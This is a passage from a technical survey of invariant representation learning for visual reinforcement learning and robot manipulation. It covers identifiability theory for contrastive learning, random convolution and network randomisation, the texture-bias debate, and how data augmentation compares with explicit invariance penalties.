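The first term measures how much the two outputs disagree. H is the entropy, which is high when the outputs for different images spread evenly over the available range. Without the entropy term, the encoder could remove all disagreement by giving every image the same output, which would carry no information about the image.

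An invented example shows how the terms interact. The encoder has a single output. The target's position and the table's colour are independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. The augmentation replaces the colour with a new random value.

| What the encoder outputs | Disagreement | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constant 0.5 | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| Half the target's position | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
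| The table's colour | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| The target's position | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest possible loss is zero, and an encoder that extracts the content and rescales it to fill the range evenly always reaches it. No optimal encoder can use style. If its output depended on the table's colour, the output would rise or fall steadily over some range of colours, because the encoder is smooth. The augmentation sometimes changes the colour within that range, so the two outputs would sometimes differ and the loss would exceed zero. The entropy term prevents the encoder from dropping part of the content, because it then could not fill the whole range.

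In theory, even small changes are enough, because if every colour must give the same output as its near neighbours, all colours must give the same output. In practice, wide changes still matter because training only approaches the optimum. In the example, if the augmentation shifted the colour by at most 0.05, an encoder that output the colour would have a loss of about 0.0008, which is hard to tell from zero.

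Most practical methods replace the entropy term with a comparison between images. The InfoNCE loss, which the popular method SimCLR uses, takes a batch of K images and asks the encoder to match each view with the other view of the same image:

−log [exp(sim(z_i, z′_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z_i, z′_j)/τ)].

Here z_i and z′_i are the vectors for the two views of image i, sim measures their similarity, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar vectors. A constant encoder makes all K candidates equally similar, so the loss is log K, no better than guessing. With very many images, the denominator acts as an estimate of entropy, so the theorem helps explain why contrastive methods such as SimCLR work.

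### The choice of augmentations defines the content

The theorem defines content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, without reference to any task. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the choice of augmentations implicitly determines what counts as content, and they urge caution in areas such as medical imaging.

For the robot arm, colour jitter changes the table's colour and the target's red together. Both are therefore style, and an ideal encoder discards both, even if the arm needs the red to find its target. Random cropping does not change colours, so the table's colour is content, and an ideal encoder keeps it. Cropping also moves the whole scene within the frame, so the target's position in the image becomes style. Its position relative to the gripper remains content as long as both stay in view.

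Content and style therefore match the causal and spurious features only if the designer chooses augmentations that change every spurious feature and no causal one. If the table's colour stays in the vector, a policy trained on data from the two benches can still use the colour to predict where the target is.

Randomising a feature makes it style only if the feature differs between the two views. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar, 2021) identifies this problem in an earlier method of training encoders for robots. The encoder learned from simulated videos with random textures by picking out a video's true later frame from among frames of other videos. Because both frames of a video had the same texture, the texture helped the encoder find the match. Rabinovitz and colleagues instead rendered the later frame with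 a new random texture. The resulting features, tested on rigid objects and a rope, were much more robust to changes in background, texture and lighting.

Photographs pose the same difficulty, because crops and colour jitter leave the same background in both views. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out the main object, had an image generator paint four new backgrounds, and used pictures with different backgrounds as the two views. On Waterbirds, where water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when they used the generated pictures only as extra training images. They also gave more weight to combinations with high error when training the final classifier. That technique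 reached 91.6% without any generated pictures, so the new backgrounds were not the main source of robustness.

### Testing the theorem on numbers and rendered scenes

Von Kügelgen's group first tested the result on synthetic data with five content and five style variables, which a random neural network mixed into observations. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE, then tried to predict the original variables from the encoder's output. They scored the predictions by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

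Content scored at least 0.98 in all four versions of the test. Style scored 0.07 or less when all the variables were independent, but 0.37 when variables within each block were correlated and 0.80 when content also influenced style. The 0.80 is compatible with the theorem, because content then predicts much of the style. The 0.37 arose because correlated content needs fewer outputs, and the encoder filled the spare ones with style because this raises the entropy. An encoder with too few outputs kept only part of the content, mixed together. A designer who does not know how many content variables there are cannot choose exactly the right number of outputs.

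For images, the group created Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered scenes that each show one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight. Ten continuous variables describe the object's position, rotation and hue, the background's hue, and the spotlight's position and hue. Some of these variables depend on others. For example, the hare's hue tends to be close to that of its surroundings, as camouflage. The encoder had eight outputs.

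The experiment compared ordinary augmentations with real interventions, which change the scene variables themselves. The first column of numbers is the share of objects that a simple classifier identified correctly from the encoder's output, and the others are R² scores, averaged over three runs.

| Difference between views | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
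|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image: colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Scene: new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Image: large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Image: small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Scene: new positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Image: small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
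| Scene: new positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, colour distortion removed the background's hue, and cropping preserved it perfectly. With small crops, the encoder kept only the background's hue, which is an extreme case of the table-colour problem. Even for the object's class, accuracy fell to 0.14, about what guessing among seven objects would achieve.

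The result for class contradicts the theorem, since none of these augmentations changes an object's class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect shortcuts, in which the encoder matches the views by some easier feature. They also note that colour distortion produces colour combinations found in no real scene in the dataset. These combinations add new variables, and any that stay constant can replace class in the vector.

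A low score can mean that augmentation made a feature style, or that the encoder ignored the feature because an easier one was enough to match the views. With small crops alone, the spotlight's position scored 0.00. It scored 0.93 when colour distortion was added, which stopped the encoder from matching views by the background's hue. The cropping was the same in both cases, so the encoder trained with crops alone had ignored a feature it could have used. The score of 0.93 also undermines the group's claim that crops and colour distortion together leave class as the only content. Changing the scene itself did not fully solve the problem either. With new positions, the spotlight's hue was the same in both views, yet the encoder lost it.

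Adding more augmentations did not always remove more information. When the group added image rotation to small crops and colour distortion, the R² of a linear fit to the background's hue rose from zero to 0.34. How much hue information remained also depended on the layer. With small crops and colour distortion, the R² for hue was 0.02 at the output but 0.58 at an intermediate layer, so a policy connected to that layer could still use the hue. The group saw similar trends, with some caveats, on more than a million photographs of objects moved by a real robotic arm.

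### ReLIC

In an earlier causal account, *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) made the stronger assumption that content and style are independent. They also assumed that only content influences the tasks of interest, and they treated each augmentation as setting the style to a particular value. The independence assumption fails at the two benches because the bench is a confounder. The block result of von Kügelgen's group allows such dependence and also establishes what the encoder recovers, which the earlier theory does not.

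The method, ReLIC, adds an invariance objective to a contrastive loss. The encoder predicts which image a view came from, and a penalty measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the augmentations change. Mitrovic and colleagues prove that if style does not affect these image-level predictions, it does not affect predictions of any coarser classes either. For example, an encoder that can tell individual cats and dogs apart regardless of lighting can also tell cats from dogs regardless of lighting.

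ReLIC was tested in reinforcement learning on 57 Atari games by giving an existing agent a second encoder trained with the new loss. In these 2020 results, the agent scored above human level on 51 games, compared with 49 for each of three competing self-supervised losses and 34 for augmented images without such a loss. Its median score was 833% of human level, against 820% for CURL, the closest competitor, and 132% for augmented images alone. Most of the gain therefore came from using any self-supervised loss, and the invariance penalty added little by this measure. The scores measure how well the agents learned the games and are weak evidence of how they would perform with altered colours or backgrounds.

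### Separating the block and using other kinds of views

*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) explains why the content stays mixed, using views that shift an object's horizontal and vertical position by independent random amounts. If both shifts have the same variance, their sum and difference are also uncorrelated, and an encoder that outputs the sum and difference fits the data as well as one that outputs the two positions.

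Smith's solution is to give each image its own recorded augmentation strength s. If the horizontal variance is e^s and the vertical variance is e^(2s), the covariance between the sum and difference of the horizontal and vertical components is proportional to e^s − e^(2s). This is zero only at s = 0, so images with other strengths reveal that the two components have been mixed. On simple pictures of shapes, moderate variation in strength raised the average correlation between individual outputs and true factors from 0.84 to 0.93, while strong variation lowered it to 0.58. The method needs augmentations that each change one known factor, which is difficult with stored photographs.

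A policy that reads the whole vector can learn to undo the mixing. The mixing matters more when a person or program uses individual variables. *DSReg* (2026) gives the examples of a controller that moves one object and a monitor that tracks one factor.

In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) present an apparent counterexample to the idea that leaving content unchanged is useful. They generated data from points on a sphere and trained encoders with InfoNCE. When the views could differ in all three coordinates, a linear fit recovered the points with an R² of at least 0.99. When one coordinate was the same in both views, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five ways of generating observations, and to 0.72 for the fifth. They prove that the encoder can lower its loss by shrinking the coordinates that differ.

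This is consistent with the block result, which guarantees recovery of only the unchanged coordinate, and only up to an invertible function that a linear fit may miss. But it qualifies the rule that encoders discard whatever the augmentations change. Training favors discarding a changing feature only if enough unchanging ones remain to spread out the encoder's outputs. When every coordinate changed, none remained, so the encoder kept them all. The spare outputs in the synthetic test by von Kügelgen's group encoded style for the same reason.

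Views can also come from neighbouring moments in a video. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study an encoder trained to give such views similar outputs while keeping the distribution of its outputs Gaussian. If the hidden variables are independent Gaussians whose values at the two moments have correlation ρ, a squared term has correlation ρ² and a cubic term ρ³ (0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9). Any nonlinear function of the variables therefore agrees less well between the two moments than a linear one, so the optimal encoder recovers all the variables up to a rotation or reflection. Within the class of worlds they study, only Gaussian variables give this guarantee.

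*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to scenes that respond to an agent's actions. Recovering the effects of actions requires data in which the agent takes different actions in the same state. If an arm always moves left from a certain position, we can't tell from the recordings what the movement caused and what would have happened anyway.

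### What the theory leaves out for an agent

None of these theorems refers to reward. Bisimulation defines relevance through rewards and transitions, so the same feature can matter in one task and not in another, or at only one stage of a task. For example, an arm that lifts the only object on the table and then places it on the mat of the same colour needs the object's colour only for the second step. Under colour jitter, the colour would count as style in both steps. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* that two of the several popular objectives they analysed, all of which maximise mutual information, can produce representations that are insufficient for the best policy.

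When an encoder also learns from the critic, the critic's loss favours keeping the target's red colour if it helps predict return, even while an invariance objective penalises keeping it. The block theorem covers only the objective of agreement and spread, so it does not determine whether such an encoder keeps the colour.

Invertibility is another strong assumption for an agent, because the gripper can hide the target just before contact. Stacking frames does not help if the target has been out of sight for longer than the stack covers. Work on visual reinforcement learning often makes a similar assumption. *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (2023), for example, assumes that each observation uniquely determines both the hidden state and the irrelevant visual factors.

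A spurious feature that no augmentation changes stays in the content. If bench 1 has a cable in the corner of the picture and bench 2 does not, colour jitter can hide the difference in table colour, but the cable's outline remains. An ideal encoder keeps the outline as well as the target's position, and a policy can then rely on the cable instead of the table's colour.

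## Experiments with randomised textures and colours

Random convolution changes an image much more than colour jitter does. It can turn a blue table purple and a red target green in the same frame, and replace the wood grain with another pattern, but the table and target keep their shapes and positions. In the identifiability theory, colour and texture therefore become style, while shape and position remain content.

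### How a random filter recolours an image

A convolutional filter with kernel size k takes a window of k × k pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, and computes three new values for the middle pixel. Each new value is a weighted sum of all 3k² numbers in the window. Training normally sets the weights, but in random convolution the program repeatedly draws new random weights and never trains them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(3k²), which keeps the overall spread of pixel values about the same.

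A 1 × 1 filter looks at one pixel at a time, so it works as a random recolouring. Suppose the nine weights happen to give

new red = 0.1·red + 0.3·green + 0.6·blue

new green = 0.8·red − 0.5·green + 0.2·blue

new blue = 0.3·red + 0.1·green + 0.5·blue.

| Part of the scene | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red target | (1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.3), green |
| Blue table | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), purple |
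| Blue table in light shade | (0, 0, 0.9) | (0.54, 0.18, 0.45), slightly darker purple |
| White table | (1, 1, 1) | (1.0, 0.5, 0.9), pink |

The distance between the table's blue and the blue of its shaded part shrinks from 0.1 to 0.08, and the distance between the target's colour and the table's shrinks from 1.41 to 0.81. The second distance is still ten times the first, so the target's outline remains easy to find.

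Unlike hue rotation, the filter also recolours the white table, but it does not completely hide the original colour. If the weights are independent with standard deviation σ, each channel of the blue table has standard deviation σ across filters. Each channel of the white table is a sum of three weights, so its standard deviation is 1.7σ. White tables therefore have more extreme values on average, and the bench still weakly influences the colour, as in a soft intervention.

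Larger filters also mix neighbouring pixels, which changes texture. The kernel size determines the smallest shape the filter preserves. In an example from Xu's group, a small filter largely preserves the outlines of cobblestones, while a large one distorts them as it would texture.

Their argument for why larger shapes survive compares windows. Two windows inside the same shape contain similar pixels, and windows in different shapes contain dissimilar ones. If the filter roughly preserves these differences, the borders between shapes stay where they were. Let p and q be two windows, written as lists of 3k² numbers, and let U be the matrix of filter weights. The filter stretches the distance between them by the ratio

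r = ‖Up − Uq‖ / ‖p − q‖.

It would preserve relative similarity exactly if r were the same for every pair. If the weights are independent and normal with variance σ², r²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each output channel.

For 1,000 windows and σ = 1, the theorem gives a 90% probability that no pair has a ratio above 5.8, and a 90% probability that no pair has a ratio below 0.01. This range is too wide to guarantee much. A simulation on PACS images is more informative, with 80% of the pairs having ratios between 0.56 and 2.87. If the difference between one pair of windows is more than about five times the difference between another pair, the filter will usually keep the first difference larger, so it tends to preserve strong edges but may lose faint ones.

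The bound is the same for every kernel size because it applies to whole windows. Kernel size still matters because a window larger than an object always includes some of the surroundings, so no two windows lie wholly inside the object.

Choi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization*, measured how kernel size affects the accuracy of classifiers trained with random convolution. They trained classifiers on plain handwritten digits and tested them on four other collections of digits. Accuracy fell sharply as the kernel grew, which is unsurprising for images of only 32 × 32 pixels. The drop was gentler on PACS images of 224 × 224 pixels. They instead passed the image through the same 3 × 3 filter up to ten times. After ten passes, each pixel depends on a 21 × 21 window, but the nearest pixels count most. This raised average accuracy on the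 other digits from 74.8% with ordinary random convolution to 78.3%, and randomly changing contrast and slightly displacing pixels at random raised it to 81.4%. With a different filter for each pass, accuracy was only 74.7%.

Recolouring alone produced most of the accuracy gain on digits. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, average accuracy on the four unseen collections was 53.5% without augmentation and 57.0% with colour jitter. Recolouring a tenth of the training images with 1 × 1 filters raised it to 69.2%. Adding larger kernels raised accuracy by less than two more percentage points.

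### Network randomisation

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, had already used random convolution to train agents. They place a random layer with a 3 × 3 filter in front of the policy network and draw new weights at every training iteration. The layer passes the frame on unchanged with probability 0.1, because training on filtered frames alone can be difficult. Of the proportions tested, 10% unchanged frames gave the best results on unseen scenery. Placing the random layer deeper inside the network made results worse.

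The loss has two terms:

L = L_policy + β‖h(f(s)) − h(s)‖².

The first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss, computed on the filtered frame f(s). The second term, which Lee's group call feature matching, penalises differences between the policy network's responses to the filtered and clean frames, where h is the output of the network's second-to-last layer. They give this term a small weight, β = 0.002. At test time, the agent passes each frame through ten random filters and averages the resulting action distributions. Averaging made performance better and steadier, but using more than ten filters added little.

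In the first experiment, agents trained for 100 million time steps on a single CoinRun level with a blue desert background. They then played the same level with 26 other backgrounds. All agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of coins collected, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Training background | Unseen backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
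| PPO alone | 100 | 34.6 |
| Grey images | 100 | 26.9 |
| Inverted colours, half the time | 95.0 | 37.5 |
| Cutout | 100 | 41.9 |
| Colour jitter | 100 | 43.1 |
| Random layer | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Random layer and feature matching | 100 | 78.1 |

Three methods that regularise the network instead of changing the images (dropout, a penalty on large weights, and batch normalisation) did no better than PPO alone. Feature matching restored perfect play on the training background, but its gain on unseen backgrounds was smaller than the variation between runs.

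Lee and his co-authors also tested whether the network responded similarly to matching moments when the backgrounds differed. They took a frame from one episode, found the frame with the most similar vector in an episode with another background, and then searched the first episode for the closest match to that frame. This second search ended within one frame of the original 18.9% of the time for PPO and 67.8% for the full method.

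A larger experiment trained agents on 500 levels with half of the game's themes for backgrounds, floors, characters and obstacles, and tested them on 1,000 levels with the other half. Agents trained with the full method collected the coin in 58.7% of levels, compared with 39.8% for those trained with cutout.

The other two tasks were three-dimensional. In DeepMind Lab, a first-person maze game, the agent had 90 seconds to collect objects worth ten points each, and the walls and floors were changed for the test. In Surreal, a simulated robot arm had to lift a block, and the table, floor and block looked different in the test. Here Lee's group also compared the method with domain randomisation, in which PPO trained on several versions of each training scene.

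| Task | PPO, one scene | PPO, several scenes | Random layer, one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab | 55.4 ± 33.2 | 218.3 ± 99.2 (16 scenes) | 358.2 ± 81.5 |
| Surreal block lifting | 59.2 ± 31.9 | 168.8 ± 155.8 (25 scenes) | 356.8 ± 15.4 |

The random layer produced a new appearance at every iteration, while domain randomisation had only 16 or 25 fixed ones. The random layer's advantage may come entirely from this greater variety, so the comparison does not show that filtering images is better than changing the simulator.

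The small CoinRun test also differs from the problem of the two benches. Its background never changed in training, so the background could not predict the right action. The agents failed because the new backgrounds were unfamiliar, and the random layer helped them handle unfamiliar colours. Lee and colleagues used image classification to test a feature that does predict the answer in training. They trained a network on bright dogs and dark cats and tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 40.3% without augmentation, which is worse than guessing, and 84.4% with the random layer.

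Simpler changes to brightness helped much less in that test. Colour jitter reached 43.5% accuracy, probably because it only scaled brightness by between 0.5 and 1.5, which leaves most bright dogs bright. Inverting half of the images should have removed the correlation, since it makes dogs dark as often as bright, but accuracy was only 47.1% and varied greatly between runs. This is possibly because inverted photographs are easy to recognise, so a network can learn one rule for normal images and the opposite rule for inverted ones. Random filters differ every time, so there is no such pair of rules to learn. Turning all images grey gave 70.9% accuracy.

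### Later tests on agents

The large gains did not carry over to every game. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests random convolution on three other platform games, Climber, Jumper and Ninja. On unseen backgrounds, the method from Lee's group averaged 0.97 times the score of plain PPO. Training directly on filtered frames averaged 0.95, and a method with a different invariance objective averaged 1.06. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

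Colour changes may help most when the training images vary little. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that in the original experiments on Factor World, a simulated manipulation benchmark, colour jitter reduced overall generalisation except where training variation was very low. In the paper's new runs, colour jitter slightly improved generalisation, so this pattern is not firmly established.

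Researchers still regularly use random convolution in reinforcement learning, often alongside random overlay. On DMControl-GB, a benchmark of simulated bodies with altered colours or video backgrounds, *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random convolution does better on the hard colour changes and random overlay does better on the videos, so each works best on changes that resemble the ones it makes. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) applies one or the other to each batch with equal probability.

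*VIGOR* (October 2026) reports that an agent that learns a model of its environment generalised well with any of three augmentations (random convolution, overlay, or masking bands of spatial frequencies). The paper credits a requirement that the agent's internal states stay consistent, and concludes that the choice of augmentation is not the source of robustness. The experiment supports this conclusion only for augmentations that, like these three, change the image strongly and leave the agent's body in place. Any such augmentation gives the consistency requirement useful differences to remove. An augmentation that hid the body, or one that barely changed the image, would be a harder test of the claim.

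### Texture bias and the role of shape

Lee's group explained their results partly by an idea then new in image classification, that networks tend to recognise objects by texture rather than shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had reported this bias in 2018 in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. A standard network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. The 97 people tested relied mainly on shape. When Geirhos's group trained the same kind of network on images with randomly chosen painting styles, it came to rely on shape and became more robust to many kinds of image distortion.

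This suggested the simple explanation that randomising texture makes a network use shape, and that using shape makes it robust. Random convolution does make networks rely more on shape. Xu and colleagues found that on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 25% to 48% with filtered images, and to 55% when they blended filtered images with the originals.

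The evidence for the second step of the explanation is weaker. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) concludes that it does not. According to the paper, painting styles help because they are a strong form of augmentation, and the preference for shape is mostly a by-product. The results from Xu's group fit this conclusion, though they cover only two networks, too few to settle the matter. The network with the stronger preference for shape recognised slightly fewer sketches than the other, 16.9% against 18.1%, compared with 10.3% without augmentation.

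In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also dispute the first finding. They object that the conflicting pictures gave texture more area than shape, because the second texture covered the background too. They also note that the human observers answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn attention to shape. In their own test, they removed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling.

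However, by the group's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The network might have lost more accuracy if the smoothing had been as thorough as the shuffling.

The outcome of this dispute matters less for an agent than it may seem, because shape can be as spurious as colour. The outline of the cable at bench 1 is an example of a spurious shape.

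Texture can also be useful. Xu and colleagues trained classifiers on three of the four PACS styles and tested them on the fourth. With blended random convolution and a loss that penalised differences in predictions between filters, accuracy on sketches rose from 55.3% to 72.0%, but accuracy on photographs fell from 86.8% to 81.8%. Without that loss, accuracy on sketches still rose to 69.7%, and accuracy on photographs barely fell. Choi and colleagues found that ordinary random convolution reduced accuracy even on images in the training style, from 95.4% to 92.8%.

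### What stays in place

A random filter recolours both relevant and irrelevant objects without moving them, so we cannot tell from high scores on new CoinRun backgrounds whether the agent seeks the coin or just runs to the right.

Robots show a similar limit. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) varied one factor at a time in the training data for six manipulation tasks. Policies trained with one kind of visual variation did reasonably well under another kind but had limited success when the table height changed.

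Changing colours can sometimes help agents handle new positions. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) used a small game in which a white block must jump over a grey obstacle at the right moment. The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can have 11 heights, giving 286 versions. The agents learned from recordings of perfect play in 18 of them. When the 18 were spread widely, agents with ordinary regularisation solved 17.8% of the other versions, and agents with random convolution solved 50.7%. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 points over 100 runs. Random convolution never moved the obstacle, so it cannot have worked by simulating new positions. It may have helped by making it harder to memorise the exact pixels of the 18 recordings, each of which contains only one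 jump.

### When colour identifies the goal

Agarwal and colleagues then changed the game so that colour mattered. The agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. All the methods solved the green versions. On new red versions, random convolution now lowered the success rate to 6.2%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary regularisation.

This happens because the filter turns red into one random colour and green into another, and nothing else in the frame shows which was which. An encoder that responds identically to every recolouring of a red obstacle must respond the same way to a green one, although the two require different actions. Agarwal's group did better with their own method, which trains the encoder to give similar vectors to states that require similar actions now and later. It solved 37.9% of the red versions. In the original game, where colour was irrelevant, combining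 this method with random convolution gave the best result, 87.0%.

Lee and colleagues acknowledged that their method would fail if good and bad objects had the same shape and differed only in colour. They tested a milder case, a CoinRun level with a gold coin to collect and a silver one to avoid. The agent succeeded, but the layout of the level was fixed, and they suggest that the agent could tell the coins apart by location. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that an agent can still use colour after this training.

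Their other example is more convincing, though they give it only as an argument. If an agent must open a door with a key of the same colour, random convolution should do no harm, because the same filter recolours everything in the frame, so the key and door still match even though their original colour is lost. The same should be true for a robot arm that must put an object on the mat of the same colour.

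A robot that follows instructions often needs to know the absolute colour of objects. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) gives an example with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. In simulation, a coloured spotlight chosen to cause failure reduced the model's success rate to zero on three sets of LIBERO tasks. Training with strong colour changes, including hue rotations of any size, seemed to solve the problem. Success rates under the spotlight rose to 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2%, close to those in normal light.

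When the group then gave their models grey images, a model trained with the colour changes still succeeded in up to 90.5% of attempts, having learned to do without colour. This was a disadvantage when a physical arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. The original model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials, but models trained with the colour changes succeeded in at most 48.8%, about what an arm would achieve by picking a ball at random and never dropping it.

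Watanabe and colleagues obtained much better results by leaving hue unchanged and varying only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The arm then chose and delivered the right ball in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. A lamp mainly changes how bright and vivid a ball appears, so the narrower augmentation still covered most of the lamp's effects. This augmentation would not help at the two benches, where hue itself is spurious.

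Recolouring the whole image is unsuitable when hue is spurious for one object but informative for another. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (Qi and Yang, 2026) therefore recolours only selected objects. During training, the simulator supplies a mask for each object, and the program fills the masked areas with a single random colour. An indicator light elsewhere in the scene, whose colour may determine the right action, keeps its colour. Across seven simulated settings with objects in new colours, the policies succeeded 72.5% of the time. The best alternative with colour randomisation reached 35.1%, but it also used a different encoder, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the masks.

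Unlike random convolution, this approach requires the designer to know which objects may change colour. It also fills all the selected objects with the same colour, so it would be the wrong choice for the red and blue balls.

Recolouring can also teach a robot to use colour. *ReShoot* (2026) uses a generative model to change the appearance of recorded demonstrations. In one test, a physical arm was instructed to deliver a blue cube while another object was present. A policy trained only on the original recordings succeeded in none of 21 trials, while a policy also trained on the altered demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 21. Under the original instruction, the policy trained on both succeeded in 50% of trials and the policy trained only on recordings in 70%, but with 20 trials each, that difference could be chance.

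## Measurements of invariance: augmented data alone against an explicit invariance objective

A policy can act correctly under every table colour in its training data and still process each colour differently inside the network. Training on altered images allows this because the loss scores each output separately. For imitation learning with a random alteration T, the loss is

E[ℓ(f(T(o)), a)],

where f(T(o)) is the network's action for the altered image, a is the expert's action and ℓ measures the error. A frame with a blue table and its copy with a white table count as two unrelated examples. No term compares them, and the inside of the network matters only through the final action. An invariance objective, such as the feature matching that Lee and colleagues added to random convolution, supplies the missing comparison.

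In a hypothetical example, two units in a network encode the target's position p. One responds only if the table is blue, the other only if it is white, and the arm moves to the sum of their outputs. The units' output vector is (p, 0) for a blue table and (0, p) for a white one. The sum is p either way, so the loss is zero. On a green table, both units or neither might respond, and the arm would move to 2p or 0. An invariance objective penalises the difference between the blue-table and white-table vectors during training.

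Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) observed a simple case of such inconsistency in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved on a 3 × 3 grid with two equally good paths to the goal, and each observation included a number, +5 or −5, that had no effect on the task. Agents trained with both numbers solved the task with either one, but took the same path for both only 86% of the time. Agents trained with an invariance objective always did. Reward alone could not correct the inconsistency, because both paths earned the same amount.

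### When augmentation alone gives an invariant function

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that augmentation minimises the average error over altered copies, which need not produce an invariant function. They prove that it does for linear models with a strictly convex loss, such as squared error, when the alterations form a group that acts linearly on the input. Averaging a model's predictions over all the alterations gives an invariant function, and with a convex loss this never increases the error. The average of a linear model is also linear, so training can reach it.

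In the earlier example with inputs x1 and x2, whether the weight on x2 reaches zero depends on the alteration. Adding noise of variance v to x2 reduced its weight to 1/(2 + v), which is never zero. Reversing the sign of x2 in a random half of the copies averages over a whole group, which adding noise does not do. This makes the covariance between x2 and y zero, and the weight on x2 is then exactly zero.

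Neural networks have no such guarantee, because the same network usually can't compute the averaged function with different weights. Lyle and colleagues trained small networks on either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and measured how much the outputs varied across the four rotations of a picture. The outputs varied little on new pictures of the kind used in training. But as the digit network's outputs came to vary less across rotations of digits, they varied more across rotations of clothing, so the network had not learned to ignore rotation in general.

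They recommend averaging the outputs over altered copies of the input at test time, as Lee and colleagues did with ten random filters. If the average covers every transformation in the group, the result is invariant by construction. Averaging over four rotations takes little compute, but no finite set of random filters covers every possible recolouring.

### Early objectives for agents

In their larger experiments, Slaoui and colleagues trained each regularised agent on a single version of the environment. They used recoloured versions only in the penalty, which compared the network's last hidden layer on two renderings of the same state.

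They justify the penalty with a bound on the return. Let ε be the most that a change of background can alter the action distribution in any state, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, the returns under two backgrounds differ by at most

2·r_max·ε/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1 − γ comes from summing differences over time. The other arises because different actions lead to different states, so the two runs can drift further apart at every step. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01, because above that it exceeds the largest possible difference. A tighter version caps the difference at each step, but the practical case for the penalty depends on the experiments.

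In a version of CartPole with coloured backgrounds, agents trained across half of all possible colours scored worse than agents trained with the penalty, which learned about as quickly as agents that saw only a white background. This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty, since the penalised agents also had the easier job of learning from rewards on one background. Slaoui and colleagues also measured how much the estimated value of the same state varied between backgrounds, which is more relevant here. The standard deviation, averaged over ten training runs, was 10.1 for agents trained on white, 6.2 with randomised colours and 3.7 with the penalty. Randomised colours therefore removed only about two fifths of the variation.

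It is less clear which part of the network should be invariant. Slaoui and colleagues found that penalising changes in the network's output interfered with learning, while penalising changes in the last hidden layer did not. DrAC, a later method, nevertheless penalises changes in the outputs of both the actor and the critic.

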